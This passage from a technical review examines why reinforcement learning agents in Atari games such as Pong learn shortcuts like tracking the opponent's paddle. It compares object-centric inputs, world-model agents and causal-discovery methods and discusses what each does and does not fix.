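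The guarantee holds only if the agent cannot work out the deleted information from what remains. Removing only the vertical distance between the paddles would leave both heights in the list, and a neural network could subtract one from the other. Delfosse and colleagues found that networks can reconstruct missing relations. When they removed all the relations and kept only the objects' properties, agents with a neural network did clearly worse in only one of nine unmodified games, while agents with a decision tree did worse in six.

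The causal knowledge in this method comes entirely from the person. The near-perfect correlation between the ball's height and the opponent's doesn't show which to delete, and an agent that received the opponent but not the ball might also win ordinary Pong. The person deletes the opponent because they know the agent has to hit the ball. This knowledge may not apply to another game. Colour is irrelevant in Pong, but in Ms. Pac-Man it distinguishes dangerous ghosts from vulnerable ones.

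A person can also supply this knowledge through the reward. Delfosse and colleagues gave some SCoBots extra reward for staying level with the ball, originally because agents rarely score in Pong at first. To beat the opponent, the agent usually has to hit the ball with the outer three pixels of its paddle, and a random agent needs about 2,230 steps to see any reward. With the extra reward, an agent early in training made a winning shot about every 820 steps. The researchers observed that the resulting agents didn't rely on the opponent, even though it was still in their input, but a person had again decided in advance that the ball was what mattered.

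### Are symbols needed to cure the Pong shortcut?

Delfosse and colleagues present SCoBots as evidence that researchers can find and correct such problems only if the agent's concepts are readable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* rejects a stronger claim, which it attributes to them, that only symbolic extraction (describing the scene as named objects and properties) can solve the Pong problem. Quentin Delfosse and Kristian Kersting co-wrote both papers.

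The OCCAM results are convincing on one narrow point, that agents don't need symbols to avoid the shortcut. Object masks and binary masks contain no names, coordinates or relations, yet agents that use them play perfectly against an invisible opponent and fairly well on LazyEnemy. Symbols are not sufficient either, since agents with the coordinate list scored −21 and SCoBots with the full list of objects learned the shortcut. The SCoBots in the 2025 preprint scored 17 on LazyEnemy, against 16 in ordinary Pong, but if the researchers had deleted the opponent from the agents' input, as in the original study, they succeeded because of that deletion.

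A mask, however, leaves the opponent visible, so the agent can still learn to use it, and the wide range of scores suggests that some agents do. Researchers can't identify those agents by inspecting the mask or the network; they have to test them on an altered game. A SCoBot's decision tree revealed the shortcut before anyone had built LazyEnemy, and deleting the opponent then made the shortcut impossible. A programmer could also delete the opponent from a mask by leaving out its box, but would first need to know that the opponent was the problem and have a tool that can distinguish the opponent from the ball.

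In principle, OCCAM also needs no knowledge about particular games, as its researchers claim, because an object or binary mask requires only a box around each object, which a general motion detector might provide. In their experiments, however, the boxes came from OCAtari, which contains separate code for every game. A less accurate tool might be good enough. When Delfosse and colleagues hid each object 5% of the time and shifted its position by random errors of typically 3 pixels, agents with a neural network learned about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. This again tested learning in an unchanged game, so it doesn't show whether the agents would cope with a changed one.

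### Objects that a network finds for itself

*An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Yoon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested agents that got their descriptions of objects from a neural network rather than a programmer. The network first learned from unlabelled images to divide each scene among a few slots, each a set of numbers that ideally describes one object. A PPO agent then learned to choose actions using the slots as input. Some world models also use slots, but these agents had no world model.

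The researchers built four simple tasks in which a red ball moves among coloured shapes. In one, the ball has to reach a blue square without touching anything else, and in another it has to push the square to a target area. In the other two, it has to find the odd one out, either among whole objects or by a single property such as colour or shape. They trained three agents of each type for 2 million steps.

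In the unchanged tasks, slots helped most when the agent had to compare objects. Agents with the best slot method, SLATE, solved about 98% of the odd-one-out episodes, while agents with one undivided code or a fixed grid of image patches failed. Slots gave no clear advantage in reaching the square. In the pushing task, SLATE only matched an ordinary convolutional network, and the other slot methods failed.

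The part of the agent that reads the slots mattered as much as the slots. SLATE agents normally used a transformer, a network that can compare every slot with every other. When Yoon and colleagues replaced it with a simpler network, success in the two odd-one-out tasks fell from about 98% to between 23% and 24%. Like the Freeway results for SCoBots, this suggests that an agent doesn't benefit from an object-centric representation unless the rest of its design can use it.

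Yoon and colleagues also tested the agents zero-shot on new numbers and colours of objects. Agents with slots generally coped with a different number of objects, but in several tasks so did other agents. Changing the colours of the shapes to avoid had little effect on any agent. In the odd-one-out tasks, though, new colours sharply reduced the success of every type of agent that had done better than chance. The success rate of agents given a perfect description of the scene fell from almost 100% to 30% or less. Their input coded each type of object as a whole number, and they had never encountered the numbers for the new types, much as the Amidar agents had never encountered pigs. Agents with slots did better than the agents given perfect descriptions in all but one comparison.

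None of these tests changed how an object behaves, so they can't show whether slots would help an agent on LazyEnemy or in Freeway with stopped cars, where hand-coded object descriptions often failed.

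## Whether learning to predict the game helps

An agent can still depend on a misleading cue when it has a world model, which predicts what will happen next, because the model learns from recordings of the same game. If the opponent's paddle follows the ball in every recording of Pong, it will also follow the ball in the games the model generates, so a policy trained on those games can learn to rely on the paddle, just as it could in the original game.

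*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* tested six pixel-based algorithms on altered games, but none of them uses a world model, so the results can't show whether learning to predict the game helps. Experiments with world-model agents usually measure how well they play the unchanged game or how quickly they learn it.

### How DreamerV3 learns from imagined games

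DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2023, is one of the best-known agents of this kind. It compresses each screen into a short code, called a latent state, and learns to predict how this code changes. The latent state has two parts. The first, h, is a running memory of the game so far. The second, z, is a list of discrete choices that describes the current screen. At each step the model does four things:

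1. It updates the memory from the previous latent state and the last action: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).
2. It predicts the probabilities of zₜ from the memory alone, without using the new screen.
3. It computes zₜ again, this time from the memory and the new screen oₜ.
4. From hₜ and zₜ it reconstructs the screen and predicts the reward and whether the game continues.

Training reduces a loss with four terms, which in outline is

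L = L_image + L_reward + L_continue + L_latent.

The first term measures how far the reconstructed screen differs from the real one. The next two penalise wrong predictions of the reward and of the end of the game. The last compares the results of steps 2 and 3,

L_latent = KL( q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ) ),

where q gives the probabilities computed with the new screen, p gives those predicted without it, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL is zero only if the two agree. DreamerV3 uses this term twice. One copy trains the prediction to match the code, and a weaker copy trains the encoder to produce codes that are easier to predict.

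Once the model can predict z, it can generate sequences of play without seeing the screen. At each step, it samples z from its prediction, the policy picks an action, and the model predicts the next step. DreamerV3's policy learns from the predicted rewards in these sequences, and its input is the latent state instead of the screen. The agent then plays the real game with the improved policy, adds the new experience to its stored data, updates the model, and trains the policy on newly predicted sequences.

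This loop gives the agent a lot of practice from little real play. Researchers often test it on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows 100,000 actions per game, or about two hours of play. The agent chooses an action every fourth frame, so this comes to 400,000 frames, 1/500 of the 200 million in a standard training run.

Other agents use the same loop with different models. STORM replaces the recurrent memory with a transformer, which has direct access to earlier steps. DIAMOND predicts the pixels themselves with a diffusion model, which starts from a noisy image and removes the noise in several passes, guided by recent frames and actions. Its policy trains by playing in the generated frames.

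### Why an accurate model can still teach a shortcut

Suppose a model predicts the training game perfectly. In every situation that can arise there, and for every action, it gives the right probabilities for the next state and the reward:

p̂(s′, r | s, a) = p(s′, r | s, a).

Any policy π then produces the same distribution of games in the model as in reality, and so the same expected return:

Ĵ(π) = J(π).

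The policy that tracks the ball and the one that tracks the opponent's paddle therefore do equally well in the model, as they do in real Pong. Training in the model is no more likely to produce the first policy than training in the real game is. A perfect model reduces the number of real games the agent needs for practice, but the simulated games contain the same misleading cue.

The equation also covers only what can happen in the training game. One model might calculate the ball's next position from its previous positions, while another also uses the height of the opponent's paddle. As with the lamp and the gate, the two models could predict ordinary Pong equally well but make different predictions once someone froze the paddle.

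Even if the model correctly represents that the ball drives the opponent's paddle, the policy can still learn the shortcut. As long as the model generates only games in which the opponent plays normally, the positions of the ball and the paddle stay correlated, and the policy can use either. To break the correlation, the model would have to generate games in which the paddle stands still, and a person or a procedure would have to choose that intervention. A causal world model could then simulate LazyEnemy without anyone having to edit the console's memory.

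Prediction could also help because training a model to redraw the screen encourages it to keep the ball's position in its latent state, whereas a model-free network can discard it. But the policy doesn't have to use everything in the latent state, and the training only weakly encourages the model to keep the ball, because the ball covers about one of the 4,096 pixels left after these agents shrink the screen to 64 by 64.

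An agent could also use its model to plan, trying out several sequences of actions in the model and choosing the one with the best predicted result, instead of following a learned policy. It would then have no separate policy to learn the shortcut, and would fail on LazyEnemy only if its model did. DreamerV3, DIAMOND and STORM do not choose their actions this way.

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) warn in *stable-worldmodel* that tests close to the training data can't distinguish a model that has learned how an environment works from one that exploits correlations in the data. They also cite research on learned physical systems in which models fitted trajectories accurately without recovering the laws behind them.

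A poor model may even strengthen the temptation. In the earlier worked example, the agent's reading of the ball had an error variance of 16 and its reading of the paddle had one of 4, so the best policy gave the ball a weight of 0.2. Suppose the policy instead trains in a model that draws the paddle well but the ball badly, which raises the ball's error variance to 60. The best weight for the ball is then

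(1/60) / (1/60 + 1/4) = 1/16,

or about 0.06. These numbers are invented, but real world models do have trouble with the ball.

### Strong agents with weak models

Lu and colleagues examined five agents that had learned Pong under the Atari 100k limit: DreamerV3, DIAMOND, STORM, TWISTER and Simulus. TWISTER resembles STORM but also learns to tell the true future state from false ones. Simulus turns each frame into discrete tokens and predicts them one after another, much as a language model predicts text.

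The researchers froze the five models and let a separate PPO agent, trained in real Pong, play inside each one. The agent picked every action from the frame the model had just generated. Besides the vanishing and reversing balls mentioned earlier, the agent's own paddle disappeared in DIAMOND's model, TWISTER's model produced impossible collisions between ball and paddle, and STORM's model responded wrongly to the agent's actions. These are examples, and the same fault could occur in several models.

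The generated games looked consistent when the agents' original policies played them. Each policy had developed alongside its model, so it may have kept to situations that the model handled well. This resembles policy confounding, in which an agent's representation works only along its usual route.

As mentioned earlier, new policies trained entirely inside the models of DIAMOND and STORM did far worse in real Pong than the original agents, even though they learned by each agent's own method. The same happened with the other three agents, and in most of the Atari games that the researchers tried:

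| Agent | What its model predicts | Original agent in Pong | New policy in Pong | Atari games in which the new policy scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Latent states | −5.5 | −20.9 | 23 of 26 |
| DIAMOND | Pixels | 19.7 | −9.6 | – |
| TWISTER | Latent states | 17.7 | −13.3 | 22 of 26 |
| Simulus | Tokens | 20.8 | −11.6 | 22 of 26 |
| STORM | Latent states | 18.7 | −21.0 | 26 of 26 |

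The study left DIAMOND out of the wider comparison because each game would have taken about 17 days on one graphics card. The gap between Simulus's new policy and the original agent varied a lot from game to game. The new policy scored 30.8 points in Freeway against the original agent's 31.6, but 0 in Kangaroo against 8,220.

Each result comes from a single training run, but the pattern across four agents and 26 games is hard to attribute to chance. The games were unchanged, so the results don't show how any of these agents would cope with LazyEnemy.

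#### Why the original agents played so well

Lu and colleagues suggest that the model may only need to be useful near the situations the current policy produces. During normal training, a policy that exploits an error in the model soon plays the real game, and the new recordings help correct the model, which can't happen if the model is frozen.

To test this explanation, they trained the agents for one and a half times the usual period and stopped updating the model at different points. DreamerV3 finished at 1.0 in Pong when the updates continued, and between −19 and −21 when the updates stopped. DIAMOND's score fell from 20.8 to between 11.4 and 16.2. STORM lost many points only when the updates stopped before the end of the usual period, and Simulus did no worse without the updates. The explanation is therefore at best partly right.

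Repeatedly playing the real game can therefore correct some of a model's errors, but it can't correct a policy that relies on the opponent's paddle, because that policy also wins the real game.

#### How much did extra weight on the ball help?

The penalty for errors around the ball probably helped by less than the reported 5.8 to 12.0 points. For each model, Lu and colleagues tried three strengths of the penalty and kept the one that scored best in real Pong, which was also the measure they reported.

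The wrong penalty strength could also lower scores. A policy trained in DIAMOND's model scored −9.6 without the penalty, −1.0 with a strength of 0.01, and −18.7 with a strength of 0.1. When the researchers trained the models on a second set of recordings, from STORM, even the best strengths improved the same four models by only 1.8 to 4.6 points.

STORM's model didn't improve, probably because its main fault was its response to actions, which a better picture of the ball doesn't fix. The method also relies on a person to decide that the ball matters, as did the extra reward given to SCoBots for staying level with the ball. Lu and colleagues did not test whether policies trained with a clearer ball depend less on the opponent's paddle.

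#### Better recordings, better models

Frozen models sometimes do better. In *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, Kim (2026) trained PPO agents in the 26 real games and recorded 100,000 steps of play from each. The agent acted at random at the start of a recording, and the share of random actions then shrank towards zero. Kim trained transformer world models on these fixed recordings, then trained new PPO policies entirely inside those models.

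The new policies reached a median score of 0.770 in the real games, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the recorded expert scores 1. They outscored the expert in Amidar, Gopher and Seaquest.

Several differences from the Pong study could explain this success. The expert reached late stages of the games that a beginner never sees, and its random actions gave the model examples of what happens after a mistake. Kim also chose the model size separately for each game and used a separate network to predict rewards. Neither study compared these explanations directly, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

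Kim warns that a model trained only on a flawless expert's games usually fails once the policy departs slightly from the expert's play. Including random actions in the training games solves that problem, but the opponent's paddle in Pong still follows the ball. Kim, too, tested the policies only on unchanged games.

### Planning when the picture changes

Maes and colleagues tested world models on altered tasks without retraining them. Their software can change the colours, sizes, shapes and physical properties of objects in many simulated environments. It includes Atari games, but the published robustness test uses Push-T, in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position.

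The test covered three models trained on expert recordings: LeWM, PLDM and DINO-WM. All three predict codes for future images instead of pixels, and DINO-WM takes its codes from a vision network already trained on other images. A search procedure proposes sequences of actions, the model predicts where each leads, and the procedure looks for a sequence that ends close to the goal. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

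| What changed | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20.0 |
| Agent's colour | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| Block's colour | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| Background colour | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Agent's size | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Block's size | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Agent's shape | 26 | 52 | 18 |
| Block's shape | 12 | 14 | 8 |

(In a separate test on unaltered Push-T the three models succeeded 78% to 94% of the time, so these figures are comparable only with one another.)

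Changing the background colour does not alter the task, but it cut the success rate of LeWM and PLDM from about 51% to 6%. Changes in size and shape are less clear evidence because they can also affect how the block moves when the agent pushes it. DINO-WM's success rate fell little when the agent or the block changed colour, but it was already so low that it could not have fallen much.

These failures show that learning to predict doesn't automatically teach a model to ignore irrelevant colours. Planning didn't prevent the failures either, even though these agents had no learned policy that could have picked up a shortcut of its own. The failures don't show which cues the models relied on, since a network can fail on any unfamiliar picture.

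#### Does a smaller prediction error mean a better plan?

Maes and colleagues also recorded the models' prediction errors in 256 attempts in each of four settings, ranging from the expert's training data to random play with every visual feature altered. Errors were larger in the less familiar settings. Within each setting, though, the errors in successful and failed attempts largely overlapped for both LeWM and PLDM.

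A model can have a low average prediction error and still get wrong the detail that matters for the task. It might predict almost everything in the scene correctly but misplace the one edge that the agent has to push, just as a model of Pong can get every pixel right except those of the ball.

Kim found a closer link between prediction and performance. In three of the four games tested, the model size with the lower prediction error on held-out recordings also produced better policies, and in the fourth, both sizes worked about equally well. But Kim compared different models on the same unchanged game, whereas Maes and colleagues compared attempts by the same model. So prediction error may be a reasonable way to choose between models for a familiar game but a poor guide to whether a particular plan will work.

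### Learning an altered game from the start

Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025), in *STORI*, tested DreamerV3 and STORM on altered versions of Breakout, Boxing, Gopher and BankHeist. They trained new agents on each version, in three runs of 100,000 steps each. The results therefore show how well the agents can learn an altered game, but not whether an agent trained on the ordinary game would cope with the change.

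Some alterations made the games much harder to learn. DreamerV3 averaged 60.7 points in ordinary Breakout and 8.7 when random actions replaced 30% of its choices. STORM's average fell from 24.2 to 9.2. These drops are not evidence of a shortcut, because random paddle movements make a player miss more balls whatever cue they use.

Agents retrained on an altered game can also learn a new way to avoid the alteration. In BankHeist, the player drives a getaway car through a series of mazelike cities and robs banks. One altered version hid the city blocks in 75% of frames. DreamerV3 averaged 850 points in that version and 562 in the ordinary game, although the scores varied widely between runs. It had learned to stay near the city gates, move from city to city, and rob only nearby banks, so the missing blocks hardly affected it. STORM explored the cities more widely and scored 43. DreamerV3's high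 score therefore doesn't show that it had learned to cope with missing information.

In another version of BankHeist, the game occasionally moves the car to a different city without warning. Barsainyan and colleagues repeated one action for 1,000 steps and measured the variance of the game's states and the variance the models predicted. The actual variance was about 300 higher than in the ordinary game, while the predicted variance was higher by about 0.01 or less.

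The figure of 300 is a difference between variances, not a ratio, although the paper's conclusion describes it as a 300-fold underestimate. It may also rest on very few events, because the researchers used a probability of 0.001 per step for this version, so the game would move the car only about once in 1,000 steps. Still, a policy that trains in imagination will never encounter rare events that the model leaves out. If only a rare event distinguishes a misleading cue from the right one, training in imagination could remove the experience that would have corrected the agent.

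### Predicting objects instead of screens

If world models neglect small objects, having them predict each object separately could address this. This combines a world model with the object-centric inputs that helped some model-free agents cope with new colours. Researchers can get the objects from a network that discovers them without labels, or from one given examples labelled by a person.

#### How slot attention finds objects

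Slot attention, which Francesco Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a common way to discover objects without labels. It divides an image among a fixed number of slots as follows:

1. An encoder turns the image into a grid of feature vectors x₁, x₂, …, one for each location, and adds information about where each location is.
2. The slots s₁, s₂, … start with random values.
3. For every location i and slot j, the network calculates a matching score mᵢⱼ from the location's features and the slot's current contents.
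4. The slots compete for each location. Slot j receives the share Aᵢⱼ = exp(mᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(mᵢₖ), so the shares of one location add up to 1. If two slots have scores of 2 and 0, they receive about 88% and 12%.
5. Each slot takes the average of the features at all locations, weighted by its shares, and a small network uses this average to update the slot.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat a few times, typically three.

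A decoder then turns each slot into a partial image and a mask, and combines them into one picture. Training adjusts the whole network to make this picture match the original. Competition between slots encourages them to represent different parts of the image, but training doesn't identify which objects matter to the player or which objects affect others. In Pong, for example, a slot that describes the opponent's paddle is as correct as one that describes the ball.

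#### OC-STORM

Zhang, Jelley and colleagues (2025) show why they think such help is necessary in *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. They trained STORM on Hollow Knight, a modern action game with detailed scenery. STORM's world model reconstructed the background accurately but left out the player's character and the boss the character was fighting.

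In the OC-STORM agent, a person marks the important objects in a few frames, for instance 6 to 12. A ready-made video network called Cutie then tracks these objects and produces a list of numbers for each one. The world model receives these lists together with a small version of the whole screen. At each step, it relates the objects to one another and to the screen, then follows each of them through time. It uses the result to predict the next latent state, the reward and whether the game ends. The policy trains in imagination as usual.

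On Atari 100k, with five runs per game, OC-STORM averaged a human-normalised score of 134.8%, compared with 114.2% for STORM. The median rose only from 42.5% to 43.8%. In the 13 games where the tracker could find all the important objects, the average rose from 147.7% to 186.2%, and in the others it barely changed. In Pong, OC-STORM scored 21 and STORM 18. OC-STORM also learned faster than STORM in most of the Hollow Knight fights.

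All these results measure how well agents learn from limited experience in unchanged games. In Pong, the marked objects are the ball and both paddles, so the misleading cue, the opponent's paddle, has its own entry in the agent's input. Leaving that paddle unmarked wouldn't remove the cue, because the agent also receives the whole screen. The researchers trained some agents on the marked objects alone, and a person could delete the opponent from those agents' input, as Delfosse and colleagues did with SCoBots.

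Zhang and colleagues also tried object masks in place of the lists of numbers. These agents averaged 107.2%, slightly less than ordinary STORM. But in the OCCAM experiments on LazyEnemy, masks did well and plain lists of coordinates failed completely. The input that helps an agent learn fastest may not be the one that helps it most when the game changes, although Cutie's lists contain more than coordinates and the two sets of agents differ in many other ways.

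The researchers randomly erased objects' descriptions in Boxing and Pong to imitate a tracker that loses objects. Agents did worse the more often this happened, but could still learn with some of the information missing. The erasures also occurred throughout training, so this wasn't a zero-shot test.

#### STICA and the word "causality"

*Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) uses slot attention in an agent called STICA, which learns to find objects while it learns the task, without labeled frames. A separate learned code stores the unchanging background, which leaves the slots free for everything else.

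STICA's training has two losses:

L_objects = reconstruction error + α₁ · (negative entropy of the slot codes) + α₂ · (mismatch with the predicted codes)

L_dynamics = mismatch with the next codes + β₁ · (reward error) + β₂ · (error about the end of the episode).

The negative entropy discourages the network from becoming completely certain of its codes. The mismatch terms bring the codes extracted from an image closer to those the model predicted for it. Slots have no fixed order, so STICA has to match each predicted object with an extracted one before comparing them.

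The "causality" in the title refers to scores used in the policy and in the network that estimates future reward. For each slot k, a small network calculates a causality score pₖ between 0 and 1. STICA multiplies the slot's attention weight in the decision by pₖ and then rescales the results. If two objects would otherwise receive equal attention and have scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the first gets nine times as much weight as the second. Nishimoto and Matsubara say they use "causality" to mean dependence between tokens, the units of information that the network processes, and not causality in the sense of causal inference.

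They tested STICA on eight tasks from Safety Gym, in which a simulated robot has to reach targets or press buttons among obstacles. Over three runs, it averaged 12.4 points, compared with 10.2 for DreamerV3, and had the best or joint best score on seven tasks. It also had the highest success rate on each of three tasks from the benchmark by Yoon and colleagues. Its clearest lead there was in pushing an object to a target, where it succeeded 33% of the time and DreamerV3 16%. The experiments measured learning speed and final performance on the same tasks that the agents had trained on.

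The researchers also removed parts of STICA in two of the button tasks. Predicting objects instead of whole scenes improved performance only marginally by itself, while the causality scores improved it substantially. So most of the gain came from how the agent used the objects to make decisions, as with Yoon and colleagues' slot-based agents.

Attention maps showed that STICA concentrated on the target and largely ignored irrelevant objects. That is a good sign in these tasks, because the agent has to reach the target. In Pong, the same mechanism could work against the agent. The causality scores develop while the agent learns to earn reward, and attending to the opponent's paddle earns reward in ordinary Pong. A high score for the paddle would mean only that the agent's decisions depend on it.

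## How an agent can learn which variable drives which

In Pong, the opponent's paddle moves in response to the ball, but intervening to move the paddle does not affect the ball until the two collide. A causal world model has to represent this, but recordings of ordinary play are not enough to establish it. Researchers have tried to identify which variable influences which by letting programs experiment and by favouring models with few connections between variables.

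### Two graphs, the same recordings

A causal model divides a game into separate mechanisms, one for each variable. If Pa(v) stands for the direct causes of v, the probability of the whole state is

p(v₁, …, vₙ) = p(v₁ | Pa(v₁)) · … · p(vₙ | Pa(vₙ)).

One factor describes how the ball moves, and another describes how the opponent's paddle responds to it. An intervention on the paddle replaces the paddle's factor and leaves the others unchanged, so what the model has learned about the ball still applies. *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) compares this to driving in a country where traffic keeps to the other side of the road, so the cars' positions change but drivers still stop at red lights.

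The formula doesn't determine which way the arrows point. With only two variables, the height of the ball and the height of the opponent's paddle, the same probabilities can be split up in either order:

ball → paddle: p(ball) · p(paddle | ball)

paddle → ball: p(paddle) · p(ball | paddle)

Both products equal p(ball, paddle), so both graphs fit any recording of these two heights equally well. They disagree once somebody holds the paddle still. Suppose that both heights follow a normal distribution with an average of 100 pixels and a standard deviation of 40. These numbers are invented, but the correlation between the heights is the 0.996 measured in Pong. Someone now fixes the paddle at 120:

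| Graph | Predicted average height of the ball | Predicted standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| ball → paddle | 100 | 40 |
| paddle → ball | 119.9 | 3.6 |

When the agent freezes the paddle, the ball will carry on as before if the ball drives the paddle, but will stay close to the paddle if the paddle drives the ball.

Timing helps a little, because the paddle lags slightly behind the ball. But an event can regularly come before another without causing it. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (Volodin, Wichers and Nixon, 2020) gives the example of a rooster that crows before every sunrise. Someone can learn that the crowing doesn't cause the sunrise by moving out of earshot and seeing that the sun still rises.

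According to Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World*, experiments can determine the direction of every causal link if, for each pair of directly linked variables, at least one intervention sets exactly one of the two. If setting the paddle makes it unrelated to the ball, the ball drives the paddle. If the two stay related, the paddle drives the ball. Setting both at once gives no information about their link, because the experimenter has chosen both values.

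### COMET reads the rules from memory

Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, try to recover the exact rules of a game. Their Causal Object-centric Model Extraction Tool, or COMET, uses the console's memory as well as the screen:

1. A person or an agent plays the game while COMET records the frames, the actions and the contents of memory.
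2. An object detector lists the objects in each frame and their properties, such as position and size.
3. Symbolic regression, a search for short equations that fit the data, links each property to memory. It might find that the ball's height on the screen always equals the number in a certain memory cell minus 14.
4. The same kind of search looks for the rule that updates each of these cells, and for the condition under which the update happens. If the rule involves another cell, COMET looks for that cell's rule too. It stops when no new cells turn up, which has to happen eventually because the memory is finite.
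5. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the equations and labels the cells.

For the ball's height, step 4 might produce the rule

height ← height + c,

where c is the number in another cell. GPT-4o correctly identified c as the ball's vertical speed.

Dillies and colleagues tried COMET on ordinary Pong and Freeway, using an episode of about 8,000 steps played by a person. They checked some of the results against an existing list of what the memory cells contain, and others by overwriting the cells. For example, setting the ball's horizontal speed to 0 made it move straight up or down.

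COMET correctly identified much of how both games work. In Pong, it found the cells that hold the ball's horizontal and vertical speed. In Freeway, it found how the joystick moves the chicken and why the cars have different speeds. Some cars move at every step, while a counter makes others move only every third or fourth frame.

But COMET learned the wrong rule for the opponent in Pong. The opponent moves towards the ball's height, whereas COMET's equation sets the paddle's speed equal to the ball's vertical speed. This equation holds in the vast majority of recorded steps, because the paddle keeps up with the ball. It is also simpler than the real rule, so the symbolic regression selected it.

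A model can correctly learn that the ball drives the paddle and still be wrong about how. COMET's rule and the real opponent's rule both have an arrow from the ball to the paddle, but they make different predictions when the ball and paddle are far apart. If the paddle is at the top of the screen and the ball is travelling horizontally near the bottom, the real opponent moves down. Under COMET's rule, the paddle stays where it is because the ball has no vertical speed.

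This error might do little harm on LazyEnemy. If COMET's rule for the ball is right, its model will correctly predict that the ball keeps moving while the paddle is frozen. The error would show once the paddle was released, because the modelled paddle would copy the ball's movements from wherever it had stopped, without catching up to the ball.

In Freeway, COMET's rule for the cars' movement wrongly included memory cell 22 as a cause. The cell contains −1 throughout play and changes to 0 only when the game is over and the cars stop. Overwriting it doesn't change the cars' speed. A penalty for using a variable where a constant would do could have prevented this error.

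Dillies and colleagues propose that COMET could correct such mistakes by intervening. For instance, it could change the ball's speed and see whether this directly changes how the opponent's position updates. They also suggest asking a language model to choose the more plausible rule. In the published experiments, only the researchers intervened, to check the finished model.

COMET needs access to the game's hidden memory, which a player doesn't have. Dillies and colleagues respond that most agents train at least partly in simulators, and that an exact model could serve as a standard for methods without such access. They did not train an agent with COMET's models, so there is no evidence yet that the models improve decisions, in the original games or in altered ones.

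### Paying an agent to prove its model wrong

Volodin and colleagues let an agent look for evidence that is missing from its recorded data. The aim is to find the correct causal graph of a grid world, rather than to get a high score. In this world, the agent loses health at every step and has to eat to survive. It earns rewards by opening chests, each of which uses up a key. A button switches a lamp on and off but brings no reward.

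In two of the three versions, the agent usually picks up a key before it reaches any food. It therefore nearly always has a key when its health goes up, and a model trained on its recordings may wrongly treat the key as a cause of the increase. To disprove this, the agent has to spend the key on a chest and then eat. Added noise also makes food sometimes seem present where there is none.

A simplified example from the paper shows why noise matters. A model can predict the reward from either of two cues. The noisy cue is wrong with probability p, wherever the agent goes. The brittle cue is always right in the part of the world the agent usually visits and always wrong in a remote part. If the agent ends up there in a fraction q of its episodes, the brittle cue's error rate is q. A model trained on these episodes will rely on the brittle cue whenever q is smaller than p.

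Reaching the remote part takes a long run of correct choices between two actions. If it takes ten, an agent acting at random gets there about once in 1,000 attempts. With p = 0.1, the brittle cue is then about 100 times more accurate on the recordings than the noisy one. Recording more random play doesn't help, because q stays the same. The cues in Pong are similar. The ball gives a noisier reading than the opponent's paddle in the earlier worked example, but it remains reliable when the opponent stops.

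Volodin and colleagues therefore define the correct graph as the one that does best under the policy that is worst for it:

G* = arg min_G max_π L_π(G).

Here L_π(G) is the prediction error of a model with graph G on episodes played with policy π. In the example, the noisy cue's error is 0.1 under every policy, while the brittle cue's error can reach 1, so the definition selects the noisy cue.

To approximate this, the researchers repeat a cycle. They fit a model to the recordings, train a PPO agent to find situations that might disprove it, add the new recordings and fit the model again. The model is a linear regression that predicts each variable from all the variables one step earlier. A penalty pushes unnecessary weights towards zero, and the large weights that remain become arrows. The researchers compared three rewards for the agent:

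- The edge reward targets one arrow. If the model has X increasing Y, the agent earns X − Y, so it looks for situations in which X is high and Y is low.
- The node reward targets one variable. The agent earns more the closer it brings the variable to a chosen value, while keeping the rest of its behaviour similar.
- The loss reward equals the model's prediction error, so the agent looks for anything that the model predicts badly.

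When the items were placed entirely at random, random play was enough to find the correct graph. In the two versions with the misleading key, random play and training on the game's own reward found it very rarely at best, while the intervention rewards succeeded more often. On the version with a fixed map, which the researchers ran ten times per setting, the loss reward did best. The edge and node rewards worked quickly if they targeted the right part of the graph, but they stopped producing good policies as the number of variables grew.

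These experiments measured whether the model recovered the graph of the world it was trained in. They didn't test whether an agent could use the graph to play a changed game. The researchers also chose the variables by hand, including combinations such as having a key while collecting food.

Zhao and colleagues direct the agent towards arrows that the model is unsure about. Their reward is the sum of

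H(Mᵢⱼ)

over all pairs of variables, where Mᵢⱼ is the estimated probability that variable i drives variable j, and H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. An arrow with a probability of 0.5 contributes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 0.99 contributes about 0.08 bits. The model can also use different graphs in different situations, since pushing a door opens it only if it is unlocked.

The researchers tested how well the model predicted unfamiliar states in a simulated chemistry task, where objects change one another's colours. In one setting, it was 63.2% accurate, compared with 48.3% without the step that checks arrows by intervening. In another, removing this step made almost no difference (49.8% with it and 50.6% without). Results also varied widely between runs, so it isn't clear how much the interventions helped.

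An agent can experiment only with things that its actions affect. In Pong, it can send the ball in different directions and see the opponent follow. Shots that the opponent can't reach are especially informative, because they separate the ball's position from the paddle's and could reveal COMET's mistake about the opponent's rule. But the agent can't hold the opponent's paddle still while the ball approaches. It could not create LazyEnemy without access to the console's memory, however strongly a reward encouraged it to disprove its model.

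### Removing connections that prediction doesn't need

Other methods start with every possible connection and remove those that don't improve prediction. They usually assume that causes act on the next time step, so every connection points forward in time. They then only have to determine which current variables affect which variables at the next step.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, test each connection by leaving a variable out. Their method, CDL, predicts the next value of variable j from the action a and the whole current state s, then predicts it again without variable i. The average difference is

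CMIᵢⱼ = E[ log p(sⱼ′ | a, s) − log p(sⱼ′ | a, s without sᵢ) ],

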